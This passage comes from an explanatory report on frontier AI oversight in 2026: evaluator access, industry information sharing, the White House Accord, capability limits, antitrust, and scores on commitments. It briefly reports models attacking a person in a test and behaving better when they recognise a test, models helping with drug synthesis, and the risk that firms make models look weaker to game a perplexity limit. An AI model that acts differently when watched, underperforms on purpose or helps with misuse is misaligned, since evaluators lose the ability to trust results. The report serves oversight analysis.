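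The institute published a report on the incident on 4 August and said no harm had resulted. The report embarrassed both Anthropic and the institute, whose test had let the model reach the outside world. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default in these tests.

In October it published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains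 the improvement. If awareness explains it, the good results would be weak evidence of how the models behave in real use. Outsiders with only Anthropic's account would have had less reason to doubt that the problem was shrinking.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also learn from talking with staff, who know which records to ask for and which results their colleagues doubt. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely employees can talk to evaluators.

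On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

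Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. OpenAI has good reason to keep some secrets even from a friendly evaluator. But employees who don't know what they may share will probably tell evaluators less, whichever account is true. METR announced its findings on OpenAI's monitoring two weeks later, so the company's formal work with METR continued.

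A written agreement could reduce the uncertainty by specifying what staff may discuss with an evaluator and who decides unclear cases. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by barring the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from publicly raising safety concerns, but that commitment doesn't specify which confidential details employees may share with METR. Legal protection for whistleblowers who report wrongdoing is a separate question.

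### Standard levels of assurance

Readers have no common scale for comparing a ten-day test with a review of internal documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes one with four AI Assurance Levels. These range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. The paper comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that wants outside audits to become normal practice for frontier developers.

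With a published assurance level, readers would know how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves. METR's October review could give only limited assurance by that standard because it was based on a document that Anthropic wrote. METR's on-site team could eventually give more if it can compare managers' statements with the company's records.

Evaluators also need rules to keep them independent. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially. Gyges argues for rules closer to those for accountants, who would normally have to withdraw from checking the work of people they had lived with or dated. Commercial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, which can replace an auditor who is too critical. To avoid this, companies could pay into a common fund that an independent body would use to hire auditors.

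Cotra suggests a different check: evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists could judge their competence and rival companies could copy methods that work. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code. The November assessment showed a limit of this approach six weeks after Cotra's essay. If the best evidence would help competitors, the company will want to redact it, and the public will again have to trust the evaluator.

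Secrecy is also the main reason companies object to deep access. An evaluator who works inside several companies could leak one company's methods to another, or become a target for spies. Codenames and separate teams lower that risk but make it harder to compare companies. Deep access also costs money. Anthropic, for example, has to provide METR's team with equipment, office space and staff time. A large company can afford this more easily than a small one, and Anthropic accepts in its policy that outside governance should not burden smaller developers unnecessarily.

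The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem. METR lists 27 technical staff. If each of the six companies that signed the Accord took in a team as large as the one at Anthropic, they would need 36 evaluators, more than METR's entire technical staff, leaving nobody to test new models or develop better methods. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that access has to come with skilled evaluators and repeatable tests, EconoTimes reports. Stricter independence rules would make recruitment harder, because many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked or lived alongside those who build them.

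## What have rival companies agreed to do together?

Frontier developers employ many of the people best qualified to check a frontier model, so they are well placed to scrutinize each other. Although they compete for customers, staff and investment, they have set up a private channel for warnings, tested each other's models and signed joint promises at the White House. In 2026 some of their leaders also proposed creating an industry standards body and agreeing on limits to how capable AI may become.

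### Private warnings between competitors

The White House commitments of 2023 included a promise to share information about risks but set up no means of doing so. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the industry launched that July, took on the job. In May 2026, its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nvidia, xAI and the Chinese developers were not members. To join, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, according to the forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025).

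All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out its scope. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats to models, including who is trying to gain access to them and how;
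- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in weapons development, hacking or acting autonomously.

If OpenAI finds a pattern of dialogue that gets past the weapons filters on its own model, the same pattern may work on Claude or Gemini. OpenAI can describe it to the other members in confidence so that they can fix their models before an attacker finds it.

Members that receive such a warning may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and creating training data that fixes a known weakness. The Forum also built legal and technical measures to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Governments and independent researchers do not yet take part.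 The Forum plans to bring in other frontier developers first and is exploring ways to share information with governments.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety procedures. The Forum also used the material to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, questions that could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May it added that sharing had led to concrete security improvements at member companies. It gave no figures and no example of a flaw that one company fixed after a rival's warning, so outsiders can't judge how much the sharing achieves. The details have to stay private, but the Forum could publish how many warnings members sent and how many led to a fix.

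The Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government body of an event that meets set criteria. It warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties or triggers a duty to report. It therefore thinks voluntary channels suit near misses and early warning signs better than mandatory reports. If OpenAI had passed on the warning sign its staff saw in late May 2026, Anthropic might have searched its own test records weeks earlier, but a company can share only what the right people inside it have recognised as important.

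Commercial interests can also influence what companies share. Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* reports that OpenAI has confirmed using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model to imitate another company's. Distillation is a safety concern because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. The copy also undercuts the original's price, so companies would have reason to fight distillation even if it were harmless.

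### Testing each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's models, and they published the results simultaneously in August. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), the simulated scenarios covered misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong). The companies tested models that were already public and turned off some safeguards, so the results are better evidence of how the models themselves tended to behave than of how safe the finished products were.

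Neither company found a seriously misaligned model. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did best, and behaved better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's results. Three other OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, cooperated with misuse more readily, in some cases giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

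VentureBeat reports that both companies also found reasoning models better at resisting jailbreaks than general chat models. o4-mini was one of the models that resisted well, but it was fairly willing to help with harmful requests. A single safety score would have combined these two results.

Anthropic's finding that a competitor's model had behaved better than its own is more credible than the same claim from the competitor would have been. Rivals also have the skills and the motive to find faults in each other's models. But the exercise was limited because each company agreed to the tests in advance, and people were already using the models, so a bad result could not have delayed their release.

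In September 2026 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called for rivals to test each other's models before release. He named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Testing before release could prevent harm instead of only describing it afterwards. But it would also show each company what its competitors were about to sell, and American companies would have to give Chinese rivals access to unreleased models. Companies would avoid much of this problem if an independent tester handled all the models.

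### The warning about cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint warning that their unreleased models had uncovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing the models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so updating a single product's software would not remove them. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics.

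The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding the names of the affected algorithms, their methods, and the exact dates of the discoveries. Both have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They are also moving their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

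This was a sensible way to handle a dangerous discovery, because it warned defenders while giving attackers few clues. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check this without the dates. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, did confirm that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

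### The Accord, clause by clause

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers much more of what companies do. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum and have published safety frameworks. No Chinese or European developer signed either.

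*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The document is two pages long, and one of those pages is for signatures.

The first layer is internal controls. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, a clause that clearly reflects the previous summer's break-ins.

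The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and whether the company fixes the problems it finds. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from everyone involved in the other three layers and must ensure that the company fixes any problems.

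The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They acknowledged that governments might eventually turn the measures into law, but committed to them whether or not that happens.

The Accord's structure resembles the one Campos and colleagues proposed, but it omits their stated limit on risk. It sets no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting development or release, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different levels of danger. Even if an auditor confirmed that a company's monitoring worked perfectly, the company could still release a model that the monitoring had shown to be dangerous.

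The second layer could nonetheless have helped in 2026. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the Hugging Face break-in (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A checking team that reports to an independent board committee gives employees a way to raise concerns when executives won't listen, but it works only if the committee acts on those concerns.

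### The December deadlines

The Accord originally had no deadlines. A White House task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, met the six companies on 3 December and agreed deadlines with them. The deadlines below come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

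| Layer of the Accord | Deadline | What the deadline leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Which risks the standards must cover, and how strict they must be |
| Internal checking team | Form a team by 31 December 2026 | Its size, its powers and whom it can overrule |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | The audit standard, access to evidence, a completion date and publication |
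| Independent board committee | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | What the committee must do if it finds a failure |

Companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditor to check. Each company will then write those standards itself. An auditor could insist on stricter ones, but it is paid by the company it would have to challenge.

The signatories and the government had also not yet fully defined the "key areas" that the companies' new controls are supposed to monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on Semafor's coverage.

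Some of the December wording is weaker than the Accord's. The Accord calls for an internal team that checks the controls, whereas the December text sets a deadline for a team "to monitor model safety". That description would also fit the staff who run the controls, and the second layer adds little if the same people run and check them. The board committee only has to "aim" to meet by the end of January.

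None of the deadlines requires an auditor to finish. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, give it a narrow task and wait a year for the result without breaking its promise. It could also keep the result private, because audit reports under the Accord go to the board committee and none of the December commitments requires a public version. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, would happen to a company that missed one. Stan's description of the pledges as voluntary fits the evidence better.

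Even so, the dates make the Accord easier to check. In January, journalists can ask each of the six companies which auditor it hired and what it asked the auditor to examine. Anthropic can already point to the evaluators it announced in October. A company that refuses to answer will stand out, although Microsoft and Amazon do not have to answer.

### A start, a success or a substitute for law

The signatories mostly presented the Accord as a first step. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it more as a finished achievement, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Presenting the Accord as a first step leads people to expect stronger rules, while treating it as finished can be used to argue against them.

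Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he also gave a practical reason for relying on the companies, that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. He is partly right, since few qualified evaluators exist, but that shortage is also a reason to train more of them and give them better access. The Accord also requires an outside auditor, so its signatories must think outsiders can learn something useful.

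Supporters of light regulation also had reservations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the Accord as "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected the approach. Pascal argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the harm from the companies' unsafe decisions. Better internal controls don't change the incentive this creates. A board committee owes its duties mainly to the company, which may still lose its lead if it delays to protect strangers.

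Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing changes companies' behaviour only when combined with other tools. These include measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix faults, and a clear division of responsibilities. The Accord does fairly well on the last two, since it assigns each task to a particular group and makes the board committee responsible for repairs. But it has no common measurements and no way to tell anyone outside the company about a failed check.

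Several of the same companies joined another set of promises, the Dumfries House Principles, on 4 December. King Charles had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran further confidential discussions, according to its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", stays under human control, serves people and the environment, and shares its benefits fairly. LaCasse names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. It is unclear whether they bind anyone. They may help critics shame a company that openly abandons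 them, but they are so broad that an auditor could check almost nothing against them.

### A standards body for the industry

The Accord leaves each company to write its own standards. In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a joint body that could write one set for everyone. He wanted it to be American-led and similar to FINRA, the private organisation that oversees brokers in the United States, and argued that testing frontier models required an approach that was "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous".

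Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then began to discuss the idea. They were already talking before Amodei publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work to create a standards body, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. The body would test advanced models before their release.

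Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted the federal government to oversee their standards body. By late September, they planned to set up a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" themselves, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or in early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

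This is a large change to the proposal, because FINRA answers to a government regulator and most American brokers have to join it. A body without government backing could set common tests and publish the results, which would improve on thresholds that outsiders can't compare. But it could discipline members only in ways they had agreed to accept, and a company that disliked a result could leave.

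The body's independence would therefore depend on its rules. If the three founders appointed its board and paid its staff, they would in effect be judging themselves and each other. Smaller developers might also suspect that the founders had chosen tests that only large companies could afford. Fixed contributions, a board with a majority of outside members and a duty to publish every failed test would partly address both concerns.

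### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer could pass one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. This is more ambitious than a standards body, which would judge whether a particular model is safe enough to release. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). At about the same time, Amodei published an essay describing the present as the most treacherous stretch of AI's development, according to Faridi's *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* (2026).

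Any such limit needs a way to measure capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

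For example, if a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. Developers might agree not to go below a certain figure on a given set of texts until they had shown that their safeguards were strong enough.

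Perplexity has advantages as a yardstick. It is easy to measure, gives a single number and changes smoothly as models improve, whereas a model can suddenly go from failing a test of laboratory skills to passing it. Companies can also use it without agreeing on which dangerous abilities matter most.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Developers usually want high scores on capability tests, but under a limit they would want their models to look weaker than they are, and it is not difficult to make a model worse at predicting a particular set of texts. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so they would need to adjust their figures before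 comparing them.

Kaplan also objects that a badly chosen limit could push companies towards training methods that make models harder to trust. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A developer that had reached the perplexity limit could keep making its models more capable by using more reinforcement learning, which can also encourage reward hacking.

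A wide range of tests would be harder to game, but the companies would have to keep the tests secret and add harder tasks as models improved. The best approach may be to use perplexity as one signal among several and have outsiders run the measurements.

The proposal also needs someone to decide when safeguards are good enough for a developer to pass a limit. Altman and Brockman would have developers agree on the limits among themselves. If each developer also judged its own safeguards, the limits would add little to the existing frameworks, which let companies continue once they are satisfied with their own precautions. If rivals judged each other, they would have a commercial reason to reject each other's safeguards. The standards body or a government agency would be a better judge, provided it could see the evidence.

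### What antitrust law allows

An agreement between competitors can be illegal in the United States even if the companies have good intentions. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements as automatically illegal, including plain agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most other cooperation by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

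Sharing a jailbreak is fairly safe under these rules. It leaves every company free to decide what to build, when to release it and how much to charge, and the Forum's limits on use help keep the exchange separate from commercial plans. An agreement to slow down is much riskier, because customers would wait longer for better products and a court might see the agreement as a limit on output.

An engineers' association barred its members from competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), holding that an association can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Companies would be making a similar argument if they said that racing is dangerous and the agreement protects the public. A shared safety test is easier to defend,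 because it changes what companies compete to provide without stopping them from competing.

The capability limits fall between these cases. An agreement that nobody will release a stronger model before a fixed date would look like a limit on output. A rule that lets any developer exceed a limit by demonstrating adequate safeguards looks more like a safety standard, especially if the criteria are public and an independent body applies them. It is uncertain how a court would treat such a rule.

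On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will have to show that the companies actually agreed on something. Chief executives who independently express similar views have not made an agreement, but the plaintiffs can ask about private talks on a standards body.

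The companies disagree about how much legal protection they need. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

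Guidance is quicker and has worked before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In a similar statement, the agencies could tell AI companies which subjects they may discuss and which they should avoid, such as prices and release dates. Antitrust law would still apply if companies used safety as an excuse to shut out smaller rivals.

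But guidance only describes how the agencies intend to act. It doesn't bind the courts or stop customers from suing, as the subscribers did in September. Encouragement from the White House generally gives no immunity either. Guidance is probably enough for sharing flaws, testing models and writing common standards, because these activities are already defensible. A firm agreement to hold back more capable models would need an exemption from Congress. Alternatively, a law could set the limit directly, and the companies would not need an agreement because each would be obeying the law.

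## How well have companies kept their commitments?

Five of the six companies that signed the Accord in 2026 had also signed the White House commitments of 2023, so their record on those is some guide to how they will treat the new ones. On average, researchers found evidence to confirm that a company had done about half of what it promised. Outsiders know even less about whether companies follow their own frameworks. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, so in most places no authority had a duty to check it. Academics and nonprofits have done much of the checking, mainly from documents that the companies chose to publish.

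Most of the numbers come from three scoring exercises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that companies had done what they promised in 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored the text of company frameworks. The *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) graded companies on their safety practices, whether or not they had promised them.

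| | Wang and colleagues | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Evidence | Company documents up to the end of 2024 | Frameworks published by late 2025 | Public sources and a company survey, up to 3 June 2026 |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria | A panel's grades, based on 37 indicators |
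| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Middle | Average 52% | Median 18% | Median D- |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

OpenAI received 83%, 33% and a C. These results don't conflict, because only the 83% measures whether OpenAI kept its promises.

### The promises of 2023

The three-page White House text rarely specifies what would count as keeping a commitment, so Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original wording, such as "advancing AI safety research". A company earned a point only if it had itself published evidence that it met the indicator, so press reports and leaks did not count.

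Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so this is only moderate agreement. The researchers attribute the disagreements to ambiguous wording in the commitments and uneven detail in the companies' documents.

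OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Apple 4. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged about 45%. Inflection was the exception among the early signatories, with 37%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises better matched how the first group already did business. If so, a high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything. For instance, every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies have a commercial reason to report that anyway.

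Companies did worst at showing that they protect their model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% on this commitment, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM. The three indicators cover cybersecurity, detection of insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Only Anthropic documented an insider threat programme. Some of the zeros mean little, because the White House sought the same commitment from companies that largely did not develop models and so had few weights to protect.

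Companies also scored badly on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%, with eight companies at zero. This is harder to excuse, since a reward attracts reports only if people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with governments, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

### What the frameworks actually promise

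SaferAI's study shows how few of the promises in companies' frameworks are specific enough for anyone to check. It can't show whether a company kept its promises, because SaferAI scored only what each framework commits the company to do.

The 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each criterion receives 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A firm promise earns more than a phrase such as "we may consider".

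SaferAI considers risk analysis and evaluation the weakest dimension. This dimension covers how much risk a company will accept and how it would know it had reached that limit. No company scored above 28% on it. Risk identification has a slightly lower median score (16% versus 17%), but companies could improve it more by copying each other.

A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve companies already had on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The potential gain is largest in governance, where the combined best practice would score 75% and the median is 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt them now. In risk analysis, the combined best practice would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods.

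Some of the best provisions came from smaller developers. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for its management risk committee, while nine of the other eleven companies scored zero. Smaller developers may have more to teach, or they may find ambitious promises easier to make because their models are less likely to test those promises.

One of SaferAI's scoring criteria is whether a framework describes the most risk the company will accept for each kind of danger, either in numbers or as a scenario. On this criterion, Meta scored 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area it covers, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. xAI scored 50% because it gives a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to a "heightened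 risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

SaferAI then combines such scores through several levels. This is what happened to Meta's 75%:

| Level | Meta's score | Weight in the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Describes its risk tolerance in words | 75% | One-third |
| Defines its risk tolerance, in words and in numbers | 28% | 80% |
| Sets a risk tolerance, with a process for choosing it | 22% | 35% |
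| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 25% |
| Whole framework | 21% | |

After the weights are multiplied together, this criterion can add at most 2.3 percentage points to a company's total. It added about 1.75 points for Meta and about 0.2 for Google DeepMind. Meta finished with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%, so the two would have changed places if the scorers had given Google DeepMind 75% on this criterion, as they did Meta. Differences of a point or two between companies therefore mean little. The gap between Anthropic's 34% and Cohere's 8% is too wide to result from any single scoring judgement.

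The scores also go out of date quickly. SaferAI scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, but Anthropic's current policy comes close to making that promise. It lets reviewers publish their views as long as they protect certain secrets.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute gave seven experts a file of evidence on each company. It also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) answered. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged the grades in each of six areas, then averaged the six results.

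No company scored higher than Anthropic, which got a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. Of the eight companies the institute had also graded the previous winter, four received a lower grade and only Meta a higher one. Companies scored worst on preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, with none getting above a D+.

The survey uncovered things that a search of public documents could miss. OpenAI's response showed that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents. Wang and colleagues had nonetheless given OpenAI the point for sharing information with government because of its testing agreement, which gave it a channel to the government.

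In a few places, the Future of Life Institute could compare a company's policy with its conduct. Meta's whistleblowing policy seemed reasonable, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had written a critical memoir. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies on people who speak up.

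The Index has little information about the frameworks themselves beyond the companies' own descriptions. Anthropic reported that most of the policies and safeguards in its framework were fully in operation, and the Index gives Meta the same status. It lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs, two years after the Seoul pledge. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

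The Index's grades also reflect things that companies never promised to do, such as endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence or answering the institute's survey, so a low grade does not prove a broken promise either.

### Four ways to fail

A single score for how well a company kept its commitments can combine four problems that need different remedies: promises too vague to break, promises kept where outsiders can't see, promises broken, and promises kept to the letter without reducing the risk.

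The 2023 commitment on harms to society is the clearest example of vague wording. Companies "commit generally" to protecting children, among other things, but the text doesn't specify what they must do. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point because it works with two child protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even though end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Meta had taken a relevant step, and the commitment required nothing more specific. Vague wording can therefore raise a company's score, and better evidence wouldn't fix this, because the commitment sets no standard that a company could fail to meet.

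Companies may have kept other promises in ways the public cannot see. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members share information about risks, as companies promised in 2023. But the Future of Life Institute notes that the Forum did not specify which companies had done so or what kinds of incidents the information covered, so one member might have sent dozens of warnings and another none. Someone with confidential access to the Forum's records could check what each member had shared without making the warnings public.

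The same problem affects whistleblowing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full policy, but Google DeepMind and Meta also had rules, some of which they described only when the institute asked. A researcher who relied on published policies would have underrated both companies.

The clearest missed promise is the one made in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. By METR's count, eight of the twenty signatories still had not published one in December 2025. SaferAI names six: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. MiniMax and 01.AI joined only in the month of the deadline, but Mistral and Zhipu had nine months to meet it.

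Neither Mistral nor Zhipu had published a framework by 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline in the Seoul pledge. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it may have to give regulators a framework, but that would not fulfil its promise in Seoul to publish one. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published frameworks either, but they broke no promise because they never signed the pledge. This difference would be lost in a table that records only whether each company has published a framework.

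A company can also publish a framework and then break a promise in it. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing its evaluation results.

A company can meet the wording of a commitment without reducing the risk it was meant to address. All 16 companies in the White House study earned the point for joining a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to a consortium set up under the US AI Safety Institute. Only seven earned the point for joining a forum that shares information about risks, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum. Wang and colleagues found it unclear whether the consortium did this. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, at 92%, but eight of them received full marks because they made no models that produce either.

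Outside testing is a more serious example. In 2023 companies promised to have outsiders test their models before public release. OpenAI has kept this promise as written, and the Index praises the breadth of its testing. But OpenAI told the institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The tests could still protect the public, but not against anything the model did while employees were using it before testing was complete. To reduce that risk, OpenAI would have to test earlier than the promise requires.

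### Are the scores fair?

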